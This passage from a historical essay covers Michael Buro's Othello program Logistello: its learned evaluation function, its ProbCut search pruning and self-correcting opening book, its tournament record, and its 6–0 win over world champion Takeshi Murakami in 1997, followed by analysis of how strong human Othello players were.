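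Buro instead used about 60,000 games, compared with the 3,000 that BILL had learned from. Early versions of Logistello and REV, a program by his colleague Igor Đurđanović, had played these games over two years. The programs started from every possible seven-move opening, most of which favoured one side. They had only five to ten minutes for a game and sometimes fell into traps and lost a corner. Buro argues in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* that these mistakes were necessary for learning what a corner is worth.

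The mistakes also made the labels less reliable, as they had for BILL. Buro reduced the problem in three ways. The programs solved each game from about 20 moves before the end. From time to time, he used newer versions to find and correct obvious errors in old games. He also joined all the games into one tree and passed the results back through it by minimax. If a player had lost one game from a position but won another by choosing a better move, the position then counted as a win for that player.

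### The tournaments of 1995

Until 1997, Buro fitted the evaluation function in two steps. He first gave each arrangement in a table a value based on how often positions containing it led to a win. He then treated each type of pattern as one feature and calculated its weight. The function had 13 features, including two measures of mobility.

For the second step, Buro compared three statistical methods. The first was BILL's quadratic discriminant. The second, Fisher's linear discriminant, is a simpler version that assumes bell curves of the same shape for wins and losses, so the squares and products of the features cancel out and leave a weighted sum. The third, logistic regression, also uses a weighted sum and turns it into a probability of winning with the same formula as BILL, but it does not assume bell curves. It chooses the weights that make the recorded wins and losses most likely.

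He then played the three versions against each other. Each pair played 200 games, two from each of 100 nearly even positions, with colours reversed for the second game. He repeated some of these matches with extra time for the weaker version.

| Pairing | Minutes per game | Wins–draws–losses for the first | Score of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic v. quadratic | 30 v. 30 | 116–15–69 | 61.8% |
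| Fisher v. quadratic | 30 v. 30 | 112–15–73 | 59.8% |
| Logistic v. Fisher | 30 v. 30 | 93–35–72 | 55.3% |
| Logistic v. Fisher | 30 v. 36 | 86–24–90 | 49.0% |
| Logistic v. quadratic | 30 v. 38 | 93–33–74 | 54.8% |
| Fisher v. quadratic | 30 v. 38 | 84–30–86 | 49.5% |
| Logistic v. quadratic | 30 v. 45 | 88–26–86 | 50.5% |

The quadratic version lost partly because it was slow. With 13 features there are 91 squares and products, and even in Buro's optimised code the program searched about 20 per cent more slowly. When given 38 minutes instead of 30 to compensate, it played as well as Fisher's method.

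It did no better than that because the squares and products of the features contributed almost nothing. Buro found that the features varied and correlated with each other in nearly the same way in wins and losses. Lee and Mahajan had justified their method by pointing out that features are correlated, but a linear method can also account for correlation if it is similar in wins and losses.

The case for logistic regression over Fisher's method is weaker. By Buro's test, only scores above 59 per cent were clearly better than chance, and logistic regression scored 55.3 per cent. It did have a sound theoretical advantage, because many Othello features do not follow a bell curve; parity, for example, has only two values.

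These results apply to one program and one set of features. A quadratic formula would take less time in a program with fewer features, and it might be more accurate if wins and losses differed more. But the comparison was much fairer than any between BILL and IAGO.

### One large regression in 1997

In March 1997 Buro replaced the two steps with one. He fitted all the table entries together by linear regression, choosing the weights that gave the smallest total squared error:

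E(w) = Σ (r − e(p))²

Here r is the training score for a position p, e(p) is the program's estimate, and the sum covers every training position. The score was now the final margin in discs, or the best available estimate of it, instead of a win or a loss.

The older method valued each arrangement separately, so it counted some advantages more than once. Suppose Black holds a corner that belongs to two patterns, and positions with these two arrangements end with Black ahead by 10 discs on average. Both arrangements get +10, and the sum is +20. Logistic regression could then reduce the weight of a whole table, but it could not correct one entry without changing the others.

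Fitting the weights together avoids this. Both weights start at zero, so the first estimate is 10 discs too low. If the program corrects each weight by a fifth of the error, both rise to 2 and the estimate becomes 4. The error is now 6, so both rise by another 1.2. They eventually settle at 5 each, which gives the correct total of 10. In practice, before changing an arrangement's weight, the program averages the errors over all the positions in which that arrangement appears.

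Buro did the same for more than a million weights at once. A very similar function that he described in 1998 took 250 rounds of correction on about eleven million positions, which ran for 30 hours on an ordinary PC.

Buro measured the improvement by playing the old evaluation function against the new one at fixed search depths, in matches of 140 games. Both functions used the same patterns and training positions. The table gives the old function's score when it searched to the same depth as the new one, one ply deeper, and two plies deeper.

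| Depth of the new version, in plies | Old version at the same depth | Old version one ply deeper | Old version two plies deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 59% | 83% |
| 2 | 32% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 32% | 46% | 70% |
| 4 | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| 5 | 34% | 50% | 61% |
| 6 | 31% | 41% | 59% |
| 7 | 26% | 44% | 48% |
| 8 | 26% | 40% | 51% |
| 9 | 32% | 38% | 54% |

Buro based his estimate of two extra plies, or a tenfold speed-up, on these matches. It fits the searches of seven to nine plies, where the old version needed two extra plies to draw level. At up to five plies, one extra ply was usually enough. Logistello normally searched deeper than nine plies in real games, so the gain there was probably at least two plies, though Buro did not test this directly.

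Buro dropped the two measures of mobility from the new function. The old version had weighted them heavily, and he thought they had been making up for errors in the tables. Once he fitted the tables properly, the values for rows, columns and diagonals covered mobility well enough on their own.

The finished evaluation function was a very simple formula with a very large number of weights. A single artificial neuron also calculates a weighted sum and then applies a function such as g to it. *Michael Buro's Publication List* includes a 1999 talk called "Is one neuron sufficient to play games at world-champion level?"

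### ProbCut: using a shallow search to predict a deep one

Even alpha-beta search spends most of its time on bad moves, most of which people ignore at a glance. Many chess programs approximate this human ability with the null move. They let a player skip a turn, and if the position is still very good for that player, they assume a real move would be at least as good. Brockington notes that this does not work in Othello, where passing is often better than moving.

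Buro (1995) proposed a method called ProbCut instead. It relies on the fact that a shallow search and a deep search of the same position usually give similar results. If v′ is the result of the shallow search and v is the result of the deep one, then

v = a × v′ + b + error

The program learns a and b by searching a large number of positions to both depths and fitting a straight line to the results. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how far off the prediction typically is.

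During alpha-beta search, the program tracks two limits. The lower limit, α, is a score the player to move can already get elsewhere in the tree. The upper limit, β, is a score the opponent can already hold the player to. A position worth α or less can be ignored because the player has something at least as good, and so can one worth β or more because the opponent will avoid it. ProbCut stops searching a position if its predicted value is below α or above β by at least t × σ, where a larger t makes the pruning more cautious.

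Suppose a is 1, b is 0.5, σ is 3 discs, α is +2, β is +6 and t is 1.5. The prediction then has to be at least 4.5 discs above β or below α, which means +10.5 or more, or −2.5 or less.

| Four-ply result | Predicted eight-ply result | What the program does | Chance that the eight-ply result is outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +12 | +12.5 | Stops, treating the position as worth at least +6 | 98% |
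| +8 | +8.5 | Searches all eight plies | 80% |
| −4 | −3.5 | Stops, treating the position as worth at most +2 | 97% |

In this example, the program only has to determine whether the four-ply result is at least +10 or at most −3, not its exact value, and a zero-window search can check each bound quickly. At a branching factor of four, an eight-ply search examines about 256 times as many leaves as a four-ply one, so the program loses very little time on the shallow search if it still has to do the deep one.

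Buro chose t by testing values between 0.5 and 2.5 in matches against a version without ProbCut (Buro 2002, *Multi-ProbCut Search*). A value of 1.5 worked best, although about 1.0 was almost as good. At 1.5, a prediction that only just reaches the threshold is wrong about 7 per cent of the time. The version with ProbCut scored 74 per cent in a 70-game match against the version without it, so the benefit of searching deeper far outweighed the occasional mistake.

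The method depends on a good evaluation function. If the evaluation changes wildly from one ply to the next, σ is large and the program can rarely stop early. So besides improving Logistello's estimates, a more accurate function allowed it to skip more of the tree.

#### Multi-ProbCut

The first version of ProbCut could cut off a search only where eight plies remained. In October 1996 Buro added Multi-ProbCut, which can do so at many depths and in some cases uses a five-ply search to predict the result of a 17-ply one. It starts with very shallow checks and deepens them, so it rejects hopeless positions almost immediately. It also lowers the threshold to 1.0 in the opening but keeps it at 1.5 in the middle of the game.

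Multi-ProbCut scored 72 per cent against ordinary ProbCut over 140 games, and about 80 per cent against a full search. It searched selected lines five to seven plies deeper. The full search needed 25 times as much time to play equally well.

All of these matches were between versions of Logistello, which shared the same evaluation function and therefore many of the same weaknesses. But the idea also worked in other programs. Brockington developed his own version for Keyano, which then routinely looked four plies further ahead along important lines. He writes that the programmers of Hannibal, another leading program, had independently done the same.

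In a game with 30 minutes per player, Logistello searched every line to a depth of 10 to 15 plies and a selection of them to 18 to 23 plies. It also searched further when a corner was at stake, because an evaluation made during a fight over one can be badly wrong.

#### The endgame

On a 1997 PC, Logistello could usually find out whether it was winning with 22 to 26 squares empty, and it found the exact score one or two plies later. BILL had managed 13 to 15. A program that starts solving too early may run out of time and miss a win, so Buro also adapted ProbCut to the endgame, calling the result EndCut. It first drops lines that a shallow search suggests are irrelevant, then repeats the search with increasingly strict requirements for dropping a line. EndCut could find the probable result of most positions at least four plies earlier than an exact search.

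Brockington thought programmers paid too much attention to the endgame. The leading programs could all solve a game within a move or two of each other, so he considered it much more important to reach a winning position before that point. Doing so matters less against people, who cannot search 22 plies exactly.

### An opening book that corrected itself

If a program always picks the same move in the same position, an opponent who has beaten it once can keep winning by repeating the same moves. By the mid-1990s, programs were playing on internet servers around the clock, and their programmers could not correct every losing line by hand.

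A simple remedy is to copy the opponent's winning moves. If an opponent beats Logistello with White, the program can play the same moves the next time it has White, so a stronger opponent ends up facing its own best moves. This works only with colours reversed, so to avoid losing again with Black, the program has to find an improvement itself.

Buro's opening book was a tree of the program's stored games, with their results at the ends. For every position in the tree, Logistello also searched the unplayed moves and added the best one with its estimated value. Minimax then passed the results and estimates back to the start of the game.

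Suppose the book contains a single game, in which Logistello had Black and White had no good alternatives to the moves it played. Logistello played move X, White replied, and Logistello then played move Y and lost by 6 discs. The best untried alternative to X is W, with an estimated value of −2, and the best alternative to Y is Z, with an estimated value of +1.

1. After the loss, Black's best choice at the second decision is Z. That makes X worth +1, which is better than W.
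2. In the next game, Logistello plays X again but follows it with Z.
3. Suppose Z loses by 4 discs, and the next untried move at that point is worth −3. X is now worth only −3.
4. Logistello therefore switches to W, at −2.

The program can therefore re-evaluate an early move because of a mistake it found much later, and it explores new lines as it plays. A wrong estimate does little lasting harm, because playing the move produces a result that corrects the estimate.

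This works only if values from different stages of the game are comparable, as BILL's were. Buro required this comparability when he chose his statistical methods and called it a cornerstone of the program's strength.

By 1997 Logistello's opening book contained about 23,000 games, and several machines worked on it all day. Buro had made the choice of openings partly random in May 1996, and in April 1997 he recalculated the whole book with the new evaluation function. Other leading programs adopted variations of the method. Programs that extended their books by playing themselves found flaws in some common openings.

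### Results against other programs

Logistello entered 25 tournaments between October 1993 and October 1997. According to Buro's list, *Tournament Results*, it finished first in 18 (four of them shared), second in six and fourth in one. Its best early result was at Paderborn in 1995, where it won all 13 of its games.

Some of Logistello's defeats had little to do with how well it played. In late 1995 its operator started it with an incomplete opening book, and it lost a decisive game to a program called Eclipse. Two weeks later it played Eclipse in a 12-game match, winning seven games and drawing five.

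A much more serious rival, Hannibal, appeared in the autumn of 1996. Martin Piotte and Louis Geoffroy, who had earlier written the program Brutus, entered Hannibal in the same tournaments as Logistello. The table gives the points each program scored. The IOS events took place on the Internet Othello Server.

| Tournament | Logistello | Hannibal | Games each |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOS Open IV, 1996 | 4.5 | 6 | 7 |
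| Paderborn IV, 1996 | 17.5 | 17 | 20 |
| IOS Open V, 1996 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| IOS Open I, 1997 | 7 | 9.5 | 10 |
| IOS Open II, 1997 | 10 | 9.5 | 12 |
| IOS Open III, 1997 | 10.5 | 11 | 12 |
| Princeton I, October 1997 | 22 | 19 | 22 |

In the first six of these events, Hannibal scored 60 points out of 68 and Logistello 55.5, although Hannibal usually ran on a slower computer. Logistello was also lucky to win at Paderborn, where Keyano had a winning endgame against it but blundered because of a typing error in the code connecting two parts of the program. Brockington writes that Hannibal would have taken the title without that blunder.

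Logistello was therefore not clearly the best program in the world in the months before it played Murakami. Jay Scott's web page *Logistello* (2013) attributes the program's "persistant dominance" to a principled design with no big weakness. "Dominance" fairly describes 1993 to 1995, but by late 1996 another team had produced a program at least as good.

The new evaluation function seems to have helped Logistello catch up with Hannibal. In the second and third IOS tournaments of 1997, the two programs scored 20.5 points each. At Princeton in October, Logistello won all 22 games and finished three points ahead of Hannibal. Its computer there was about 1.8 times as fast as Hannibal's on Buro's rough scale, but that alone is unlikely to explain a perfect score.

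Tournaments between programs do not show how strong the programs were compared with people, but human players sometimes entered the open events. Colin Springer, who had written Eclipse, played in one in 1994 and tied with Logistello for second place, with four points out of five. In July 1997, Brockington wrote that the best programs "are believed to be significantly stronger" than players of world championship standard, and that the match with Murakami would show whether this was true.

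Buro retired Logistello in January 1998. He thought competition and open discussion among the leading programmers had greatly improved Othello programs over the previous five years.

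## The six games against Takeshi Murakami in August 1997

Until the summer of 1997, Logistello's successes had come mainly against other programs. It then won eight games out of eight against two leading Japanese players: two quick games against Tetsuya Nakajima on 31 July, and six games against Takeshi Murakami, the world champion, from 4 to 7 August. Althoefer wrote at the time that nobody had ever held such a match in Othello.

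### How the match came about

Cerf had declined to play IAGO in 1981, when he was world champion. In May 1993, Hans Berliner wrote in a BYTE article, "Losing the Human Edge", that players were refusing all computer challenges. A French player sent a copy to Murakami, who was angered by the remark and offered to play anyone. Murakami recalls that he already thought of programs as formidable opponents, but he knew of no leading Japanese player whom Berliner had invited to play. Berliner tried to arrange a match between his program and Murakami, but failed.

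Berliner's remark was true of Cerf, but most world champions came from Japan. Even with a sponsor, Berliner's program would not have faced the reigning champion, because Murakami had reached the semi-finals in 1988 but had not yet won the title. Murakami does not name the program, but it may have been BILL, since Berliner and BILL's developers both worked at Carnegie Mellon.

In 1995 Buro asked Murakami whether he was still interested in playing a top program, and they agreed to hold a match as soon as possible. Murakami won the World Championship in Tokyo in November 1996, which in his view made the match a "must". A few days after the win, Buro called to congratulate him and promised that Buro's employer, the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, would pay for Murakami and his wife to travel to the United States.

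Murakami shared the fear of some Japanese players that a defeat would damage the game's reputation. He agreed to play anyway, because he thought refusing for fear of losing would do more harm to a champion's authority. He also hoped to make Othello better known abroad. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in May 1997 then turned the match from a minor event into news, and all six of Japan's main television stations sent crews to Princeton.

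### Rules, computer and preparation

Each player had two hours per game. According to the *Match Rules*, Murakami could choose the clock, and he drew lots at the opening ceremony for his colour in the first game. The colours then alternated. The organisers' *Frequently asked questions about the match* explained that the players would play all six games even if one side won the first four, because 4–2 would be a very different result from 6–0.

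Murakami played on an ordinary board. Buro sat opposite him, entered his moves into the computer, and placed and flipped the discs for Logistello. Logistello's clock kept running while Buro did this and during most technical faults. If Buro made a mistake on the board and pressed the clock before correcting it, the director had to restore the earlier position and give Murakami five extra minutes. Buro was not allowed to leave the table or move about in a distracting way while Murakami was thinking.

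Logistello ran on a PC with a 233 MHz Pentium Pro processor, according to *About the players*. Buro had also used a faster machine, a DEC Alpha workstation. He had measured 280,000 positions a second on it in the middle of the game, compared with 160,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro. Logistello could have searched somewhat deeper on the Alpha than it did against Murakami.

Murakami had more to study than Kasparov had before playing Deep Blue. Hundreds of Logistello's games were available, and Buro had published the program's methods. Murakami obtained the moves of its games from earlier computer tournaments, but many of these must have been played by weaker versions that predated Buro's 1997 improvements. They could show him how Logistello tended to play, but he could not count on it to repeat an old opening or mistake.

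### Two games against Tetsuya Nakajima

Nakajima had just become Meijin, or master, by winning one of Japan's most prestigious tournaments. He played Logistello on the Internet Othello Server as part of the "Hall of Champions", which Ginsberg organised for leading game programs alongside an artificial intelligence conference in Providence, Rhode Island. Each side had 30 minutes per game. Logistello won 39–25 with White and 35–29 with Black, according to *Tetsuya Nakajima vs. Logistello* (1997).

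The second game was close. Logistello followed its opening book until move 29, in a line it evaluated as almost even. A few moves later, the predicted result from its selective endgame search changed several times before settling on a narrow win.

Logistello won that game partly by playing on squares that beginners learn to avoid. It took the X-squares g2 at move 33 and g7 at move 41. Murakami captured the corner at h1 on the next move. In return, Logistello gained mobility and, later, parity. It took the other three corners at moves 55, 57 and 59, which left only b2 empty. Murakami, who had White, would normally have made the last move, but he could not flip anything from b2 and had to pass. Logistello filled the square itself, flipping six discs.

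The last move, at b2, decided the game. Nakajima led by 35 discs to 28 before it, and he would have won if he had been able to play there himself.

IAGO had also given up corners and won, but its opponent, The Moor, was far behind in mobility. Nakajima was one of the best players in Japan, and Logistello beat him from a nearly even position by correctly judging what a corner was worth. Still, two half-hour games are limited evidence, and the second could easily have had the opposite result.

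### The six games

Murakami drew Black for the first game. The scores come from Althoefer's newsgroup posts during and just after the match.

| Game | Logistello's colour | Logistello | Murakami | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| 2 | Black | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | White | 38 | 26 | 12 |
| 4 | Black | 55 | 9 | 46 |
| 5 | White | 38 | 26 | 12 |
| 6 | Black | 37 | 27 | 10 |
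| Total | | 264 | 120 | 144 |

Logistello won all six games, three with each colour, by an average of 24 discs.

Game 4, which settled the match, was the most one-sided. Murakami writes that he had "never lost so completely and defenselessly" to a person. His last two games were closer than his first two, and he lost the final one by 10 discs. Such a small change could be chance, but the scores show no sign that tiredness or discouragement was making him play worse.

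The final scores of the three closer games do not show how close Murakami came to winning. A single late mistake can change an Othello score by more than 12 discs, as Mimura's did in the 1980 final, so a game that ended with a margin of 10 or 12 could have been one that either player might have won or one that Murakami had no realistic chance of winning. For game 5, Murakami describes the turning point in enough detail to show what happened.

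### Game 5

Murakami, as Black, had just played h3, the 35th move, which left 25 squares empty. He had about ten more discs than Logistello, but all he knew about his chances was that he seemed slightly behind.

Logistello started to look for a winning move rather than the best possible score. After about three minutes it played h5, which flipped only the disc on g4. It had calculated that this quiet move would win by at least 34–30 against any defence. Murakami had up to 12 moves left, but none could save the game as long as Logistello kept playing winning moves, which it could find by exact search.

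The final score was 38–26, a margin eight discs larger than the 34–30 minimum Logistello had guaranteed. Later mistakes by Murakami may explain some of the difference, but Logistello may also have found a better line once it had time to search for the exact score.

Murakami must have reached a losing position by move 35 at the latest, so perfect endgame play alone did not win Logistello this game. Either h3 was the losing move or he had already made the losing mistake in the opening or middle game, when Logistello was still relying on estimates. An exact search from a few moves earlier could determine which.

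If Murakami had been winning at that point, he would still have needed to play the rest of the game almost perfectly. He writes that he had rarely seen two people both play their last 12 moves without a mistake. Logistello could therefore win either by outplaying him before the exact search began, as it did in game 5, or by exploiting an error afterwards.

### What six wins out of six prove

If Logistello had the same chance, p, of winning each game, the games were independent, and draws were impossible, its chance of winning all six was p⁶. This is below 5 per cent when p is less than about 0.61, so the result rules out any lower value of p at the 95 per cent level.

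| Logistello's chance of winning each game | Chance of a 6–0 result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 61% | 5% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 94% |

If the two sides had been equal, Logistello would have had only a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six games, so the result is strong evidence that it was better than Murakami. It does not show how much better, because a program with an 80 per cent chance of winning each game would win 6–0 only about a quarter of the time.

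Adding the two games against Nakajima makes eight wins out of eight, which raises the minimum from 61 to about 69 per cent. The new figure is rough because it assumes that Nakajima and Murakami were equally strong and that half-hour games are equivalent to two-hour ones.

Logistello's margin over the six games averaged 24 discs, with a standard deviation of about 15. If the six margins were a random sample from a bell curve, the 95 per cent range for its true average margin would be about 8 to 40 discs, well above the zero expected between equal players. On the American rating scale that Rosenbloom described, an average margin of 24 discs corresponds to 240 points, more than one full class of player.

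These figures need some caution because a losing player may take risks that turn a narrow defeat into a heavy one. However, such risks are a much less likely explanation for six comfortable wins than for a single wipe-out.

#### How far back the result reaches

The version that played Murakami was a few months old. In Buro's tests at equal search depth, its new evaluation function scored about 70 per cent against the previous one.

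A standard rating formula gives a rough idea of how the older version would have done against Murakami. Under this formula, the odds multiply from one opponent to the next. Suppose the new version had a 70 per cent chance of beating Murakami, or odds of 7 to 3. The old version's odds against the new one were about 3 to 7. Its odds against Murakami would then have been

7/3 × 3/7 = 1

which is an even match. With a 90 per cent chance for the new version, the old one would still have won about 79 per cent of its games against him.

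| New version's chance against Murakami | Old version's estimated chance |
|---|---|
| 61% | 40% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 99% | 98% |

Judging by the wins alone, Logistello could have overtaken Murakami as late as March 1997, when Buro introduced the new function, but the size of the wins makes that less likely. The calculation also assumes that results between two versions of Logistello carry over to games against a person, and they may not. An improvement might help less against Murakami if it exploits another program's weaknesses, or more if it avoids traps that people are good at setting.

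A match against one player also cannot prove that nobody else could have done better. Murakami's style might have suited Logistello, or another leading player might have been stronger in 1997. But to have an even chance against Logistello, another player would have needed to be better than Murakami by at least as much as Logistello was.

### Objections to the conditions

The NEC Research Institute owned Logistello, hosted the match and paid for Murakami's trip. The rules let the institute replace any of Logistello's hardware or software at any time except during Murakami's turn. In principle, it could have changed the program between games to exploit what it had learned about him.

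There is no sign that this happened, and Buro would have struggled to do it by hand. According to the organisers' page, he did not dare to interfere with Logistello's choice of openings because he was "a lousy Othello player". Deep Blue's team had chess experts to help prepare openings and tune the evaluation. The rules also gave Murakami some protection. He received five extra minutes if repairs took place in the playing hall, and any replacement for David Parsons as director had to be acceptable to him.

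Murakami points to a different advantage. The program could try out every line in its memory, which he compares to giving a human player a second board and set of discs for working out future positions. Tournament rules forbid players to use one. A second board might have helped him considerably, but he would still have been far too slow to check more than a tiny fraction of the positions that Logistello examined. The match was also meant to compare a program with a person playing under normal rules, so this difference was part of what it measured.

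Murakami had strong reasons to try his best, even though the $4,000 prize was small compared with the $1.1 million for Deep Blue's match against Kasparov. He was playing as world champion in front of Japanese television cameras, and he knew that some of his fellow players feared the consequences of a defeat.

Murakami did not blame the conditions for his loss. He writes that he felt no frustration or regret because he knew he had done his best. His account is somewhat more credible because he did blame the conditions for Kasparov's defeat.

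### Murakami's verdict and the programmers' reaction

Murakami told a Washington Post reporter by telephone that he had been "like Carl Lewis competing with a motorcycle", referring to the Olympic champion sprinter. The newspaper printed "like a car competing with a motorcycle". Murakami, who taught English at a school in Tokyo, later used the misquotation to remind his students to work on their pronunciation.

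Murakami's comparison suggests a much larger gap than the 61 per cent minimum. He had studied Logistello's games and spent up to two hours on his own moves in each of the six games against it, so he could judge its play better than anyone who saw only the scores. But he had lost every game, which gave him a reason to describe the program as unbeatable. His recollection that he had expected to lose the match also comes from an article he wrote nearly three years later.

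The programmers were just as confident, although they too were speaking after the result. When a newsgroup reader called the win "incredible" and asked whether anyone had expected it, Scott replied that it would have been surprising if the champion had won even one game. Althoefer fully agreed but still thought the match was worth holding because some strong players had doubts. He added that some people might go on claiming to be better than the machines, as he said had happened in checkers.

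Scott's comparison with Kasparov and a player rated 2000 implies that Logistello had about a 99 per cent chance of winning each game, and so a 94 per cent chance of winning all six. The result is consistent with this, but also with a much smaller lead, because a 6–0 score is only about 1.8 times as likely at 99 per cent as at 90 per cent. Distinguishing between the two with any confidence would have required dozens of games against champions.

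Scott writes that Logistello came out of retirement in 2002 to play another human, Kenta Tominaga. Buro lists a two-page report on a match between a person and a program at a workshop on entertainment computing in Japan that year, which was probably the same match. Neither Scott's page nor Buro's list gives the score, so the match doesn't help in estimating Logistello's lead.

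## How strong the best human players were

Jonathan Cerf, who judged the programs of 1981, and Takeshi Murakami, who lost to Logistello in 1997, had both won the world title, but against very different fields of players. The weight Cerf's judgment deserves depends partly on how much the standard of human play rose between his time and Murakami's.

### The size of the field

The 1980 World Championship had seven players, each from a different country, according to the World Othello Federation. The 1981 event had nine. By 1999 each country could send up to three players, and 34 players from 15 countries took part. *The World Championships of 2025* (Freiburghaus, 2025) reports 93 players in 2025, including 20 juniors.

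Cerf's career shows how thin the competition was outside Japan. He told the World Othello Federation that he entered the 1978 American championship to write about it for a magazine and did not get very far. He won it in 1979 and became world champion in 1980, two years after that first attempt. Murakami took up the game in 1981, first reached the World Championship in 1988, and did not qualify again until 1996, when he won the title after about fifteen years of play. These are only two players, but Murakami, unlike Cerf, had to get through the Japanese tournaments first.

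The Japanese field was already large in 1980. Tsukuda sold an estimated million sets in the game's first month, and the national championship has been held every year since 1973. Murakami mentions several thousand entrants a year, but somewhat fewer compete for the main title, because the event also has divisions for women, children, players over 40 and blind players. That field was still far larger than any Cerf had to beat. The shortage of strategy books in English didn't handicap Japanese players either, and Murakami was reading such books early in his career.

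Before 1980, the Japanese champion won every World Championship without losing a game. Japanese players took 18 of the first 23 titles, and Japan remains the hardest country to qualify from "by far", according to the World Othello Federation's *Road to Helsinki, WOC 2026* (2026).

Kunihiko Tanida won the 1982 title at the age of 15. His age is evidence that people can learn Othello quickly, not that his opponents were weak. The 2018 champion, Keisuke Fukuchi, was even younger, according to *Interview with Keisuke Fukuchi* (Turunen, 2019). By then, players had been studying with strong programs for years.

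Brian Rose finished second in the 1981 world championship and won it in 2001. If he played equally well in both years, the standard at the top can't have risen much. But he may have improved along with everyone else, and he had written an Othello program in the meantime.

### Picturing the board ahead

A larger field would have helped less if Othello requires something that people do badly however much they practise. Murakami thinks it does, because one move can change so much of the board. A chess or Go player looking ahead can keep most of the present position in mind and change a piece at a time. Murakami's most extreme example is a move to the corner at a8 that flips 18 discs, six each along the column, the diagonal and the bottom edge. No legal move can flip more, because the only squares where a move could flip more are the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. Another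 of his examples, a move to e6, flips 17 discs across all eight directions.

After a few such moves, a player has to remember the colour of many discs that look different on the real board. Murakami says even experienced players make mistakes as a result. They expect to have a move that turns out to be illegal, think a disc is black when it has become white, or overlook a direction in which a move will flip discs.

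An 18-disc move is very rare, so the problem is usually less severe than that example suggests. The difficulty comes mainly from several ordinary moves in a row, because each changes what the next one will flip. This matters most near the end of the game, when a player needs an exact disc count rather than a rough judgement.

### Five empty squares

Murakami illustrates this with a World Championship game between David Shaman of the United States, who had won the title in 1993, and Karsten Feldborg of Denmark. Shaman had White and was to move. (Murakami dates the game to 1996 and says that Shaman went on to win the tournament. Murakami himself won in 1996, so the game is probably from 1999, when Shaman took his second title.)

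| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | · | B | B | B | B | · | · |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | B | B | · | · |
| 3 | B | W | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| 4 | B | W | B | B | B | W | W | W |
| 5 | B | B | W | B | W | B | W | W |
| 6 | B | B | B | W | W | B | B | W |
| 7 | B | B | B | W | B | W | B | B |
| 8 | B | W | W | W | W | W | W | W |

White is behind by 38 discs to 21 and has four legal moves. With best play afterwards, g2 wins, g1 and h2 draw, and b1 loses. Shaman thought for several minutes and played h2. The table compares the winning line with the one played, giving White's discs first.

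| Winning line | Discs flipped | Score | Line played | Discs flipped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White g2 | 1 | 23–37 | White h2 | 2 | 24–36 |
| Black h2 | 5 | 18–43 | Black h1 | 5 | 19–42 |
| White h1 | 2 | 21–41 | White b1 | 1 | 21–41 |
| White b1 | 1 | 23–40 | Black g2 | 3 | 18–45 |
| White g1 | 9 | 33–31 | White g1 | 13 | 32–32 |

The square b1 is a spare move for White. Every disc around it is black, so Black can't flip anything by playing there, and White can save it for later. If White plays it at once, Black has to pass, and White loses because it must then move first among the four empty squares in the top right corner.

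White wins by playing g2, though the move looks wrong because it is an X-square beside an empty corner. If Black replies by taking the corner or playing g1, White can win by at least 35–29. Black's best reply is h2, which flips five discs. White then takes the corner, and Black has no legal move for the rest of the game. White fills b1 and g1, and the last move flips nine discs along three lines.

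Five empty squares can be filled in at most 120 orders, which a computer can check instantly. A person has to follow 18 flips in the winning line and 24 in the line Shaman chose, then count the discs, and the totals differ by only one disc for each side. Murakami says most experienced players, including him, would have made the same mistake. He thinks people often miss the best move with five squares empty, and that finding it with 15 empty is almost impossible.

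Rose also calls the endgame the hardest part of Othello, even for experts. Still, players sometimes find moves they could not have fully calculated. In the deciding game of his 1996 semi-final against Garry Edmead of England, Murakami had seven squares left to fill and less than two minutes on his clock. He was too tense to work anything out, but the move g7 suddenly came to him. It was the only winning move, even though it helped Black take all four corners, and Murakami won 35–29.

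Players also made mistakes for reasons other than failing to picture the board. In the first game of that semi-final, with 22 squares empty, Murakami saw a winning plan that involved letting Edmead have a corner. He decided that he shouldn't need to give up any edges, played g6 instead, and lost 31–33, a mistake he blames on greed. On a 1997 computer, Logistello could usually calculate whether it was winning from that stage, so it would have had no reason to reject a winning plan to save an edge.

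### What experts know that beginners do not

Psychologists compared expert Othello players with people who did not play, using methods developed for chess. The experts were better at remembering positions from real games but not discs placed at random. They also learned a sequence of moves from a game much faster. In a third experiment, the two groups saw different clusters of discs in the same position. Chess experts have the same advantage with meaningful positions, and the usual explanation is that they remember familiar groups of pieces instead of single pieces.

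So people become expert at Othello much as they do at chess, by learning to recognise patterns. This limits Murakami's argument but does not refute it, because remembering a position on the board is easier than picturing one six moves ahead, and the experiments did not compare how far ahead Othello and chess players could see.

In *Context Dependencies in Features Used to Evaluate States*, Mitchell (1984) collected 29 measurements of a position from three programs, including IAGO, and from articles by expert players. He tested how well each one tracked the strength of about 400 positions from experts' games and about 400 from novices' games, taken with 16, 32 or 48 discs on the board. Most of the measurements tracked strength better in the novices' games.

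In the novices' games, a player who had stable discs early on always won. In the experts' games, nobody had any until late, and by then they were a weaker indication of who was ahead. Having more safe discs on the edge late in the game was a good sign for novices, but having more of them early was a bad sign for both groups, especially for experts.

The likely reason is that experts all knew the simple rules, so neither side gained much by following them, and their games were decided by something that the 29 measurements captured less well. So by 1984, expert play was already well beyond what a beginner could learn from a list of good and bad squares, though this doesn't show that it was close to perfect.

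According to an article published by the World Othello Federation, players can also sense a move's value almost at once, with some margin of error, whereas a program has to search. This was an advantage against IAGO, whose evaluation function missed things that Cerf saw, but much less of an advantage against Logistello, which used learned pattern values.

### How many discs champions lose through mistakes

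The best way to compare champions from different periods would be to have one strong program check their games and count the discs lost through each mistake. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* reports that IAGO did this for the last 15 moves of each game in the 1980 final, but no comparable figures seem to exist for the champions of the 1990s or today.

The winning margin gives a rougher measure of the loser's mistakes, because perfect play from the start ends in a draw. Each mistake reduces the best result a player can still force. If these reductions total 30 discs for White and 6 for Black, Black wins by 24. The loser's total is therefore always at least the winning margin. The table lists this minimum for three world championship finals.

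| Final | Scores | Least that the loser's mistakes cost, in discs |
|---|---|---|
| 1980, Cerf v. Mimura | 44–20, 43–21 | 24 and 22 |
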